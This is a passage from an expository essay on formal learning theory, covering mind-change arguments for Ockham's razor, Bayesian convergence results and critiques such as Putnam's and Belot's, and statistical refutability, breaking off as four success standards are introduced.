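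One hypothesis is *simpler* than another if any finite evidence compatible with the first is also compatible with the second, but not the other way round. "All ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is not black", because any number of black ravens fits both, whereas a white raven fits only the second. This definition depends only on which evidence excludes which hypothesis, so translating the hypotheses and evidence into another vocabulary cannot change which hypothesis is simpler.

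When the simpler of two hypotheses is true, the evidence will never exclude the other. To reach the truth, an inquirer must therefore at some point adopt the simpler one without proof.

The definition agrees with common judgements about which curves are simpler. Kelly imagines a scientist who measures a quantity at various points, each time confining it to a narrower interval. If the true curve is flat, then for any finite number of these intervals, some slightly tilted line will also pass through them all, so "the curve is flat" is simpler than "the curve is a tilted line". Similarly, a tilted line is simpler than a parabola, because a parabola with a slight enough bend will also pass through the intervals.

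In other cases the definition departs from what most people would call simple. Particle physicists explain why certain reactions never occur by positing conservation laws that forbid them, such as the conservation of electric charge. A theory with more independent laws permits fewer reactions. Any observed reactions that fit it also fit the theory with fewer laws, so the theory with more laws is simpler under this definition, although it takes longer to write down. The method with the fewest mind changes always adopts laws that exclude as many unobserved reactions as possible. With *n* kinds of particle it makes at most *n* mind changes, and *n* is about 200 in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. On the reactions observed so far, its predictions agree exactly with those of the laws physicists have introduced. Schulte adds that the laws that exclude the most reactions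 may require the theorist to posit hidden particles, so minimising mind changes can call for new entities, which Ockham advised against positing without need.

### A machine that emits up to three particles

Kelly's example of counting particles shows the argument in its simplest form. A machine emits particles at irregular intervals, and an inquirer who knows that it will emit at most three wants to find out the total. "None" is simpler than "one", "one" than "two", and "two" than "three", because a particle that has not yet appeared may still appear later.

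If she always answers with the number of particles she has seen, she changes her mind at most three times. No convergent method can guarantee fewer changes, because an adversary who controls the machine can hold back every particle until the method outputs "none", release one and wait until it outputs "one", and then do the same for "two" and "three".

Suppose instead that she begins with "one", in the expectation that a particle will soon appear. The adversary can then force four changes:

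1. It holds back every particle. She must eventually say "none", or she would never reach the truth if the machine emitted nothing.
2. It releases one particle and waits until she says "one".
3. It releases a second and waits until she says "two".
4. It releases a third and waits until she says "three".

Starting with "two" or "three" gives the same result, because the adversary can still bring her back to "none" first. The extra change appears whatever the true number is:

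| Particles the machine emits | Most changes for the inquirer who counts what she has seen | Changes the adversary can force on the inquirer who starts with "one" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The same reasoning applies at later stages. If one particle has appeared and she says "two", the adversary can force her back to "one" and then on to "two" and "three". That is three further changes, instead of the two she would have made if she had said "one".

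Kelly compares the inquirer to a motorist lost in a small town who asks a resident for directions. The resident sends every stranger to the motorway without knowing where they are going, so the advice carries no information about the destination. Following it can still save a detour, because a driver who tries the back roads first may have to turn round, drive back through the town and take the motorway anyway.

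### The Ockham theorems

Learning theorists have proved several general versions of this argument. Luo and Schulte, in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, study Gold's problem of learning a language from positive examples, where a language is simpler than any language that properly contains it. They show how to calculate the number of mind changes that a class of languages requires by removing languages in rounds. Each round removes every language that some finite set of examples would single out as the only possibility among those left. If the last languages are removed in round *n* + 1, some learner needs at most *n* mind changes, and no learner can guarantee fewer.

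The particle problem has the same structure. The first round removes "three", because three particles establish it, and the next rounds remove "two", "one" and "none" in that order. Four rounds mean three changes of mind. A simpler language always goes later than a language that contains it, because no examples can single it out while the larger one remains. The procedure can't start on the class of all finite languages, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many of them. That class is learnable, but the number of mind changes has no bound.

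Luo and Schulte also describe the learners that achieve the smallest bound on mind changes, and they require the smallest bound at every stage of inquiry as well as at the outset. Suppose the unknown set consists of all whole numbers from some starting point upward, and the learner sees its members in any order. Before the first number appears, there is no finite bound on mind changes. Once 5 has appeared, the starting point must be 5 or less, so five further changes are enough. A learner that wastes changes after that could still have the best possible record for the problem as a whole, so they assess it afresh after each piece of evidence.

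They prove that a learner that meets this standard may return a language only if that language alone would go last among those compatible with the evidence. Otherwise it has to wait. Angluin's algorithm for learning one-variable patterns breaks this rule. After the string 10, both "1 followed by anything" and "anything followed by 0" fit, as does the pattern that allows any string. Her algorithm picks one of the first two arbitrarily. If it picks "1 followed by anything", the string 00 then forces it to switch to "anything followed by 0", and the string 11 forces it to switch again. A learner that waited for the second string would change its answer only once.

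Kelly's efficiency theorem covers problems in which the number of effects is finite but has no upper limit. An *effect* is anything that the evidence will eventually reveal if it exists, though perhaps very late, such as a particle or a bend in a curve. In these problems every convergent method has an infinite worst case, since the number of effects may be as large as you like. Kelly therefore compares worst cases only among situations with the same number of effects still to come, much as computer scientists compare programs on inputs of the same length. He counts wrong answers, mind changes and the time at which each change occurs. The theorem says that a convergent method does as well as any other on all these measures exactly when it follows two rules:

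- It never returns an answer other than the set of effects seen so far, though it may suspend judgement.
- Once it has returned that answer, it keeps it until a new effect appears.

For every number of effects still to come, a method that breaks either rule has a worse worst case than some alternative.

The proof generalises the particle case. If no more effects are coming, a method that follows the rules makes no further errors, whereas one that posits an unseen effect makes at least one error and must retract it. If *n* more effects are coming, the adversary can make any convergent method wrong any number of times by delaying the next effect, so the number of errors does not distinguish the methods. But the rule-following method then changes its answer at most *n* more times, while the adversary can force the other to change *n* + 1 times.

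This comparison covers only what happens from now on. Someone who missed the arrival of a particle may have avoided a change of answer that an alert colleague had to make, and might think this entitles her to a rash guess now. Kelly replies that avoiding a change earlier does not justify risking an unnecessary one now. For the same reason, an inquirer who has broken the rules still does best to follow them from now on. This matters in practice because scientists often fail to think of the simplest answer in time. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* extends the theorem to methods whose answers are chosen partly at random.

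Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, replace counting with a more lenient standard, which forbids a method from returning to an answer it has abandoned. They prove that a convergent method that meets this standard never adopts an answer while a simpler one still fits the evidence. If it did, the adversary could present evidence from a situation in which the simpler answer is true until the method adopted that answer. By the definition of simplicity, this evidence would also fit the more complex answer. The adversary could then continue with evidence from a situation in which the complex answer is true, and the method would have to return to the complex answer it had abandoned.

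In that final situation the method began with the truth and gave it up for a falsehood. Genin and Kelly regard such changes as much worse than changes from a falsehood to the truth, which are a normal part of learning. Their standard also applies when there is no bound on mind changes.

But the standard gives less guidance about grue. If each grue hypothesis is a separate answer, an inquirer may try one after another without ever returning to an earlier one. This is because, under the definition of simplicity, "all emeralds are green" is not simpler than "all emeralds are grue(3)": three green emeralds fit the first and refute the second. If the question is only whether all emeralds are green or some are blue, the problem has the same form as the raven problem, and the standard requires an inquirer who answers at all to say "all green".

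### The fewest links that explain the correlations

When the data are a growing list of correlations, adding arrows to a graph makes it less simple, because the larger graph can explain everything the smaller one can. *Mind Change Optimal Learning of Bayes Net Structure* (Schulte, Luo and Greiner, 2010) applies the theory of mind changes to this problem. The optimal method returns the graph that explains the correlations with the fewest links, if there is only one such graph, and otherwise returns no opinion. Graphs count as one if they cannot be distinguished using data of this kind.

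Suppose researchers record how much coffee people drink, how well they sleep and how anxious they are. Sleep is correlated with coffee even among people who are equally anxious, and with anxiety even among people who drink the same amount of coffee. These correlations require a link between coffee and sleep and another between sleep and anxiety. Two kinds of graph explain them with just those links. In the first, coffee and anxiety both affect sleep. In the second, sleep affects at least one of the other two, for instance because coffee spoils sleep and bad sleep makes people anxious.

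The two kinds of graph imply different correlations between coffee and anxiety. In the first kind, where both affect sleep, they are uncorrelated in the population but correlated among people who sleep equally badly, since a bad sleeper who drinks no coffee is more likely to be anxious. In the second kind, they are correlated in the population but not among people who sleep equally well.

A researcher who guesses at this stage that both affect sleep must drop the guess if a correlation between coffee and anxiety turns up in the whole population. If the same correlation later turns up among equally good sleepers, she must change her answer again by adding a third link. A researcher who waited would have changed hers only once. But the guess might have been right, in which case waiting would have delayed the correct answer.

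Whenever the optimal method changes its answer, it moves to a graph with more links. The largest number of mind changes in *Mind Change Optimal Learning of Bayes Net Structure* is therefore the number of pairs of variables, which is 3 for three variables and 45 for ten. Schulte and colleagues proved that finding the output of the fastest optimal method is NP-hard, under the common assumption that randomness does not make difficult problems easy (P = RP), so no known procedure is quick in every case with many variables.

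The set-up also generously assumes that every correlation the true graph permits will eventually appear on the list, which amounts to assuming faithfulness, and that every correlation on the list is certain to exist. With random samples, we can never be certain whether a correlation is present or absent, and the nearest equivalent of a mind change is a fall in the chance of giving the true answer.

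### Worst cases and likely cases

These theorems do not imply that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The razor also does not save mind changes in every situation, since an inquirer who starts with "one" is right from the beginning if the machine emits a single particle. Kelly shows that whether the razor saves mind changes on average depends on what the inquirer already believes.

Suppose the ornithologist gives a probability of 0.3 to all ravens being black, 0.6 to a nonblack raven turning up among the first hundred, and 0.1 to one turning up later. The bold method makes one change in each of the last two cases, so its expected number of changes is 0.7. A rival method says "some raven is not black" for the first hundred birds and then follows the bold method. It makes no change if a nonblack raven turns up early, one if all ravens are black, and two if a nonblack raven turns up late.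 Its expected number of changes is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the rival does better. The bold method does better than every rival of this type only if the probability that all ravens are black is at least one half, and assigning such a probability is already a bias towards simplicity.

Even comparing overall worst cases does not favour the razor when the number of effects has no limit, because every method then has an infinite worst case. The razor does better only because Kelly groups situations by their number of effects and compares worst cases within each group. An inquirer who sees no reason to group situations this way has no reason to prefer the razor.

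Simplicity also depends on the question. If the question is whether a law is true, and evidence can refute the law but never establish it, then the law is simpler than its negation, however intricate it is. Ockham's razor is then a reason to prefer the law until it is refuted. Kelly counts this as an advantage because it explains why statisticians usually test a precise hypothesis by keeping it until there is evidence against it.

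The form of the evidence matters just as much. Schulte and colleagues also considered data that consist of a growing list of *independences* instead of correlations. The optimal method then picks the graph with the *most* links. A graph that links every pair of variables entails no independences, so any independence refutes it, and by the definition it is the simplest. The theorems support a rule about which hypotheses to conjecture first, which differs from a preference for sparseness itself, because whether the rule favours sparse graphs depends on what the evidence can refute.

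### Should anyone trust the simplest theory?

Some philosophers think that avoiding mind changes is a matter of convenience and has nothing to do with knowledge. Kelly replies that scientific institutions take retractions very seriously, and that a scientist who treats a retraction as a sign of progress should still avoid unnecessary ones. He adds that a hypothesis is verifiable if one can start with "no" and switch to "yes" at most once, so philosophers who care about verifiability already care about a first mind change. He then extends the argument step by step to a second change, a third and so on. The extension is less convincing, since the first change could matter a great deal and each later one less. But the first step is enough to show that counting mind changes is relevant to the theory of knowledge.

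Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, agrees that critics should not dismiss the argument as merely practical. He thinks its real weakness is that it gives no reason for confidence in what a simple theory predicts. Kelly holds that simplicity plays a part in choosing every scientific theory, because any theory, however well tested, has grue-like rivals that fit the same data. One rival to accepted aerodynamics agrees with every flight so far and predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Tomorrow's passengers are confident that this rival is false, but Kelly's argument shows only that anyone who believes it risks an extra change of mind.

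Salmon had made a similar complaint about Popper, who recommended bold theories that had survived severe tests but gave no reason to expect them to keep succeeding, although engineers need such a reason when they build a bridge.

Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that nobody has answered Hume, so an efficient route to the truth is the most that anyone can hope for. Kelly says something close to this when he warns readers not to believe anyone who promises immediate truth in choosing theories. Fitzpatrick accepts that no satisfactory theory of inductive support exists, but argues that prediction is so central to science that a justification of scientific method that leaves it out does not solve the problem.

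The second reply is that an inquirer could assign degrees of confidence to theories as part of an efficient method for reaching the truth. Fitzpatrick answers that those degrees would then serve the inquirer's long-run aim, but she would still have no reason to rely on them for tomorrow's flight.

Fitzpatrick's objection leaves the theorems intact but counts against the larger claim that they justify all the trust scientists place in simple theories. He grants that Kelly has shown a preference for simplicity to be a rational strategy for reaching the truth. He also mentions a way out proposed by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which is to deny that simplicity is so fundamental. In many cases where scientists seem to rely on simplicity, they may be relying on specific background knowledge instead.

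### Other defences of simplicity

Many Bayesians defend Ockham's razor by giving simple theories a higher starting probability. Kelly objects that one could justify any bias in this way. A subtler defence gives the simple theory and its rival equal probabilities. Suppose the simple theory can be true in only one way and the complex theory in ten, so that the simple theory gets 1/2 and each version of the complex one gets 1/20. If the data rule out nine versions of the complex theory, the probability of the simple theory rises to 10/11. But if the inquirer had given all eleven possibilities the same probability, the two survivors would now be equally probable. Giving the theories equal probabilities favours the simple theory over each version of the complex one, while giving all eleven possibilities equal probabilities favours the complex theory as a whole. A Bayesian can accept that everyone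 must start with some opinion, but then the preference for simplicity comes from that opinion.

Another proposal gives a higher initial probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. The length of a program depends on the programming language and on how the instruments encode the data, so this proposal also faces Goodman's problem. If an instrument recorded "grue" and "bleen" as its basic signals, different hypotheses would have short programs.

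In 1994 Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster defended simplicity as a means to accurate prediction, using a result of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A curve with many adjustable parameters fits the random noise in a sample, so it often predicts new data worse than a curve with fewer. Akaike's criterion scores a theory by how well its best-fitting version accounts for the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Kelly points out that this defence works even when we know that the truth is complex, because with a small sample a false but simple theory can predict better than the true one. The defence therefore justifies using simple theories for prediction without giving any reason to believe them.

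The argument from predictive accuracy also applies only to new data from the same source. Ice cream sales may predict swimming accidents well, but they are a poor guide to how many accidents there would be if the town closed its ice cream van. Fitzpatrick did ask for predictive accuracy, but the argument does not help his passengers, because it assumes that future data will resemble past data, and the gruesome theory of flight implies that they will not.

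A third defence comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule chosen using a random sample will do on new cases. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents it, like Kelly's, as a means-ends argument that does not assume that the truth is simple. Simplicity here is a property of a whole class of rules, which is simple if its rules cannot fit every pattern that a large sample might show. If a method picks the rule in such a class that makes the fewest errors on a large enough sample, that rule will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. This guarantee is stronger for simpler classes.

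Kelly criticised an earlier argument of this kind, which measured simplicity by the length of a rule's description. The proof works only because there are few short descriptions, he pointed out, so an equally small collection of rules with long descriptions would do just as well. Sterkenburg's version avoids this objection because it counts a small class of such rules as simple.

The guarantee is limited because the best rule in a simple class may still be a bad one. Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge of which classes contain a good rule must limit the push towards simplicity, and that the argument covers only problems that fit the framework of statistical learning theory. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) is more sceptical. It says that simplicity may be clear and relevant when comparing algorithms, but that the word is vague elsewhere and there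 is no evident reason why a preference for simple theories should guide the choice of a policy.

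## Do Bayesian updating and other rules of rationality lead to the truth?

Bayesians present their rules as categorical, binding on anyone who wants to be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a learning theorist who asks whether following such a rule leads to the truth may find that it guarantees success, that it prevents success, or that some methods that obey the rule succeed and others fail.

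A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, an assignment of probabilities to the possibilities she recognises. She responds to evidence by *conditionalising*, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the others in proportion until they add up to 1. Suppose an ornithologist gives probability 0.3 to all ravens being black, 0.6 to a nonblack one appearing among the first hundred she observes, and 0.1 to one appearing only later. After she sees a hundred black ravens, the 0.6 falls to 0 and the other two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Conditionalising determines how she revises her probabilities, but most Bayesians place few limits on her prior.

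### Putnam's diagonal argument

Carnap wanted logic to limit which prior probabilities scientists could start with. His degrees of confirmation work like a prior that scientists share before seeing any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* warns against simply equating these degrees with personal opinions, because Carnap saw them as part of the framework within which scientists form opinions.

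Putnam set two requirements for any such assignment of probabilities. If the colours of successive ravens follow a pattern that a computer could generate, the probability of the right colour for the next bird must eventually rise above one half and stay there. A computer must also be able to calculate the probabilities, because otherwise nobody could use them. He proved that no assignment meets both requirements.

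For any assignment of probabilities that a computer can calculate, there is a sequence of black and white ravens whose pattern the assignment never learns. The first raven is white if the assignment gives black a probability above one half, and black otherwise. The colour of each later raven is set in the same way, using the probability of black given the colours of all the earlier ravens. A computer could generate this sequence, because it can calculate each probability. But the assignment never gives the colour that actually comes next a probability above one half.

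This is easy to try on a rule proposed by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *m* of the *n* ravens observed so far are black, the rule gives the next one a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being black.

| Raven | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of black | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Colour chosen | black | white | black | white | black |

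The colours simply alternate, and the rule never notices.

Carnap answered that he needed to consider only laws "of finite span", on which the colour of a bird depends on a fixed number of birds just before it. Putnam's example of a missed pattern was that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Laplace's rule can't be defended this way, because it misses alternation, which is a law of finite span, but more refined probability assignments can be. An assignment that learns every law of finite span still fails on some sequence, but no law of finite span generates that sequence, so Carnap could say that missing it is no loss.

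Putnam believed that scientists escape the problem because they propose theories. His alternative was to accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, which leads to the true pattern if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg shows that this method has no advantage over Bayesian updating. If the list of proposals is part of the method and a computer can generate it, the list is incomplete, because a computer could also generate a pattern that differs from the first one listed at the first bird, from the second at the second bird, and so on. If the list may come from outside the method, perhaps from a scientist's creative intuition, a Bayesian can use it too. She gives each listed pattern some probability and converges to the true one if it is on the list.

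In the 1960s and in 1970, Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin constructed a prior that learns every computable pattern. It fails Putnam's second demand because a computer can only approximate its probabilities from below, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. Putnam's argument therefore establishes a limit on all computable methods, not a particular weakness of conditionalising.

### Certain of success

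The best-known Bayesian theorem about reaching the truth comes from the mathematician Joseph Doob. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses stated in a formal language. Roughly, if the evidence eventually distinguishes any two situations, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the following: her probability for any given hypothesis will tend to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

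The proof rests on two facts. The first is that any hypothesis about an endless data stream can be approximated by a claim that finite data can settle. The probability that the two differ in truth value can be made as small as we like. Suppose the ornithologist assigns probability 0.3 to all ravens being black and 0.0001 to the first nonblack raven turning up after bird 1,000. Then "all ravens are black" and "the first thousand ravens are black" differ in truth value with probability 0.0001. Once she has seen a thousand black ravens, her probability that all are black is 0.3/0.3001, or more than 0.999.

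The second fact is that a Bayesian's present probability for a claim is the average of the probabilities she may later give it. If she now gives 0.0001 to a mismatch between the hypothesis and its stand-in, the chance that her probability of a mismatch ever reaches 0.01 is at most one in a hundred, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.0001. So she is at least 99% sure that, once the data have settled whether the stand-in is true, her probability for the hypothesis will stay within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and almost certainly of the correct one. Repeating the argument with ever smaller margins proves the theorem.

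A Bayesian follows Laplace's rule if she thinks that each raven has the same unknown chance of being black and that all values of that chance are equally likely. Her probability that the first *n* ravens are all black is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so she gives probability zero to all ravens being black. After a thousand black ravens, she is 99.9% sure that the next will be black but still certain that a nonblack one exists. If all ravens are black, she will never come to believe it. The convergence theorem still holds for her, because its probabilities are her own and she gives this case probability zero.

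Priors without such an obvious blind spot can also fail. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results by the statistician David Freedman about learning the chances behind a repeatable process, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die. If the process has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior leads to the true chances, with probability one according to those chances, exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. With infinitely many outcomes, this condition is not enough. Freedman constructed priors that meet it and yet lead to ever greater confidence in a false hypothesis of his choosing as data accumulate. Some priors succeed whatever the true chances are, but they are exceptional.

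### Belot's complaint

"Orgulity" is an old word for pride. Belot's charge is that Bayesian rationality not only permits overconfidence but demands it.

His examples include the question of whether only finitely many swans are black, which no method solves in the limit if any endless sequence of swans is possible. A Bayesian who wants to keep an open mind might give probability one half to the hypothesis that a fair coin settles the colour of every swan. She could then list the sequences with finitely many black swans and divide the other half among them, giving the first 9/10 of it, the second 9/100, and so on. No finite number of swans will settle her opinion for good, because some continuation would bring her probability for "finitely many" above one half and another would bring it below.

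Belot proves that such an open-minded agent fails on sequences that are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite run of swans to a single sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can steer the sequence out of it whatever the first player does. Here the second player, on every turn, adds swans that push the agent's probability above one half and then swans that push it below, so the agent changes her mind forever. The sequences on which she succeeds are therefore negligible, yet by Doob's theorem she is certain that she will succeed.

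Every open-minded method fails on typical sequences, so Belot does not blame the Bayesian for failing on them. He objects that someone who knows all this might reasonably adopt the best method she can find and still think it may fail, whereas Bayesians must call these attitudes incoherent when held together.

Belot considers two replies that a Bayesian could make. She could dismiss the sequences on which she fails as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, but each is an ordinary sequence of swans that the data would eventually refute if it were false. Or she could forbid open-minded priors. Against this, Belot describes an astronomer who records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion is closer to the planet, and who wants to know whether the record is periodic. It seems odd that rationality should require some finite stretch of data to close that question for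 good.

There are also problems that defeat every prior, open-minded or not. Every Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that her forecasts will match the observed frequency of snow in the long run. But an adversary can prevent this for any forecaster by making it snow exactly when she gives snow a probability below one half, which is Putnam's construction with snow in place of ravens.

### Replies to Belot

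Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Doob's theorem needs *countable additivity*. Under this assumption, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians reject the assumption, and without it they can doubt that they will converge to the truth. Suppose the ornithologist gives probability one half to all ravens being black and one half to a nonblack raven turning up eventually, but zero to its turning up at any particular point. However many black ravens she sees, she has excluded only possibilities with a total probability of zero, so both probabilities stay at one half. If all ravens are black, she will never get closer to the truth, and from the start she gives probability one half to never getting closer.

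This is modest but perhaps not sensible, since a million black ravens would not change her opinion at all. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) raises a more serious problem. It argues that if we allow the priors that Elga and others put forward as modest, we also allow *deceptive* ones, which make an agent certain of a false hypothesis. The paper denies that such priors deserve to be called modest.

Jessica Cisewski and her co-authors attacked Belot's notion of typicality instead. In the game with two players, the second player can add enough white swans on each turn to bring the share of black ones below 1%, and then enough black swans to raise it above 99%, so in a typical sequence the share swings back and forth forever. Anyone who used typicality to judge what is likely would have to be certain, before seeing any swans, that the share will never settle. That certainty is at least as immodest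 as anything Belot complains of. They suggest judging modesty by whether agents with rival opinions move closer together as they learn new facts.

Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that most of the worry about Bayesians being certain of success disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian can then name a sample size at which she is, say, 99% sure of being within 1% of the truth. This is an improvement because she is no longer certain of success, but the 99% still comes from her prior.

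*Pride and Probability* finds that whether Bayesians converge to the truth on typical sequences depends on the question. They do for several classes of question, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which they do not.

I think typicality distracts from a simpler point, which Clark Glymour, John Earman and Kelly all made before Belot. Doob's theorem describes what an agent believes about her own future opinions. Laplace's follower is sure of reaching the truth about ravens, and so is someone who is sure that all ravens are black. At most one of them is right, so such certainty cannot be a reason to trust either.

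### Is there always a Bayesian who succeeds?

Whether a Bayesian reaches the truth therefore depends on her prior. A learning theorist will want to know whether a suitable prior always exists. In 1992 Earman conjectured that if any method solves a question in the limit, some Bayesian method does too.

The examples so far fit the conjecture. The ornithologist succeeds on every data stream if she gives "all ravens are black" any positive probability. She can also succeed on the swan question in which one colour has only finitely many members, because that assumption leaves only countably many possible sequences and she can give each one a positive probability. Every false sequence eventually conflicts with the data, so the combined prior probability of the false sequences that still fit shrinks towards zero, while the prior probability of the true one stays fixed. Her updated probability for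 the true sequence, and so for the true answer, therefore tends to 1.

The problem is harder when there are uncountably many possible streams, because no prior can give each of them a positive probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl proved the conjecture in 1997 for problems in which each observation can take only two values, such as green and blue. The general case was still open as of the entry's June 2026 revision.

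Juhl (1996), in *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities*, recommends that a Bayesian choose a prior that will lead her to the truth in every situation she regards as possible, if such a prior exists. This would rule out Laplace's prior for anyone who asks whether all ravens are black, but it would leave a great many others.

### When consistency gets in the way

Earman's conjecture concerns inquirers with unlimited powers of calculation. Conditionalising requires an inquirer to give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the evidence contradicts it, but a computer may be unable to detect the contradiction.

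Suppose a log lists every computer program in order and is meant to record how many steps each takes to stop, or 0 if it never stops. The hypothesis is that the log contains no mistakes. One method starts by accepting the hypothesis, then reads the log while running the listed programs for longer and longer. If an entry is wrong, the method will eventually detect the error, because a program listed as never stopping will stop, or another will fail to stop at the recorded step. The method then rejects the hypothesis for good, so it changes its verdict at most once.

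No computer can solve this problem while rejecting the hypothesis at the first wrong entry. If one could, it would have to settle on accepting an accurate log by some entry. We could then give it accurate entries up to that point and try 0, 1, 2 and so on for the next entry. Only one number is accurate, and the computer must reject all the others at once, so the number it accepts is correct. Repeating this for each later program would reveal which programs stop, which no computer can work out.

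In 1995 Kelly and Schulte proved the much stronger result that, for some hypotheses, requiring immediate consistency prevents even inquirers with powers infinitely beyond any computer's from finding the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "wait and see" can be a useful strategy, and that Bayesian updating does not allow it. *Bayesianism and reliable scientific inquiry* (1993) likewise shows that, for inquirers with limited computing power, some solvable problems have no Bayesian solution, so in these cases a rule of rationality hinders the search for truth.

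The same difficulty affects the theory of *belief revision*, which deals with plain beliefs instead of probabilities. Its standard rules, the AGM postulates (named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), tell an inquirer to accept new information, stay consistent, and otherwise change her beliefs as little as possible. One way to obey them is to rank the possible situations by plausibility and believe whatever holds in the most plausible ones that fit the evidence. Baltag and colleagues prove that this kind of revision can solve every solvable question, given unlimited computing power. But success depends heavily on the ranking, as it does on a Bayesian's prior. In the swan problem, an inquirer who ranks sequences by their number of exceptions will reach the truth. If she instead ranks every sequence with mostly white swans above every sequence with mostly black ones,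 she will keep believing that most swans are white, however many black ones she sees.

### What to believe in the meantime

The comparison so far has used the learning theorist's standards, and Bayesians can fairly object that these leave out much of what people want from a theory of evidence. Fitzpatrick's airline passengers, for example, want to know how confident to be today. Bayesianism gives them a numerical degree of confidence, which they can combine with what they stand to gain or lose. Bayesian rules can also be defended without appealing to the long run. Someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, or who plans to revise them other than by conditionalising, may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

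The number depends on the prior, and a passenger who started out believing the gruesome theory of flight would stay at home. Ian Hacking's Bayesian answer to Hume is that we should ask whether people change their opinions reasonably in the light of experience, not whether their initial opinions were rational. Colin Howson went further and held that conditionalising is a logic of induction, which solves Hume's problem as far as anyone can. de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that Howson's solution fails by his own standards.

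Judging methods only by convergence also raises a problem, which Belot describes in *Objectivity and Bias*. Suppose an inquirer watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and always guesses that it will continue 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Her guesses converge to the true sequence in a weak sense, since each digit is eventually right and stays right. But every sequence she guesses has equal shares of zeros and ones in the long run, and no method can settle whether the true sequence does. If convergence is what entitles her to a belief, she may believe her guess but not its obvious consequence that the shares are equal. The stricter standard of solvability in the limit avoids this problem, because a method that settles on exactly the right sequence is also right about its properties. But no method can meet that standard here, because there are uncountably many sequences.

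Bayesians and learning theorists also disagree about which possibilities matter when judging a method. Learning theorists consider every possible situation, however contrived. Bayesians can reply that nobody is arranging the swans to mislead the ornithologist, and that they have no reason to change their method because of a failure to which they assign probability zero. Everyone ignores some failures of this kind. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever and lead anyone watching to the wrong conclusion, but statisticians do not hold this against their methods.

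The two cases differ, however. The hypothesis that the coin is fair itself gives an endless run of heads probability zero, so people who disagree about the coin can agree on that. When Laplace's follower gives probability zero to all ravens being black, the zero comes from her prior alone, and the data stream she ignores is the only one on which that hypothesis is true. *Bayesianism and reliable scientific inquiry* proves that an ideally rational agent need not disregard failures to which she gives probability zero. She can base her current beliefs on her prior and still insist on a prior that would lead her to the truth in every situation she regards as possible.

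## What changes when the data are random samples?

When the data are random, no method can succeed on every possible data stream, because a fair coin and a coin with a 90% chance of heads could both land heads forever. Learning theorists instead ask for a high chance of success, but still in every possible situation. A situation is now a probability distribution, such as a coin with a particular chance of heads.

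### Improbable data and refutation

Any coin that can land either way can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a million tails in a row from a coin hypothesized to land heads 90% of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of this is 1 in 10^1,000,000, which is not zero, so the tails do not contradict it. No finite sample can refute the hypothesis in the strict sense in which a non-black raven refutes "all ravens are black".

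Popper suggested that scientists should decide to treat highly improbable events as ruled out, but he saw no principled way to choose the cutoff. A cutoff alone would not be enough, because every sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in a million. A rule against one-in-a-million events would therefore reject fairness whatever the outcome. A scientist has to choose in advance which samples will count against the hypothesis, and the same sample can count against it under one reasonable choice but not under another.

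In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022), Genin asks which hypotheses are refutable, rather than when data have refuted one. He calls a hypothesis statistically refutable if, for any chosen bound, some method keeps the chance of rejecting it when it is true below that bound at every sample size, while the chance of rejecting it when it is false tends to 1 as the sample grows. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if its negation is statistically refutable. Genin points out that computers meet no higher standard. Radiation in space can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and engineers can make the chance of a wrong result as small as they like by repeating the calculation, but not zero.

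"The coin is exactly fair" is statistically refutable but not statistically verifiable, because a coin with a 50.0001% chance of heads produces almost the same data. For this reason, *Confirming the Null* (2024) argues that scientists place too much emphasis on exact hypotheses. If the coin is fair, enough flips will strongly support the claim that its chance of heads lies between 49% and 51%, but never the claim that it is exactly 50%.

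### Four standards

At a fixed sample size, a method's chance of returning a given answer is the total probability of all the samples that lead to that answer. Suppose a method calls a coin fair if 100 flips give between 40 and 60 heads, and otherwise calls it biased. If the coin is fair, the method has about a 96% chance of being right. If the coin has a 60% chance of heads, the method still has about a 54% chance of calling it fair.

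Write P_s(M_n = A) for the chance that method M returns answer A after *n* observations when the actual situation is *s*, and A_s for the answer that is true in *s*. The four standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

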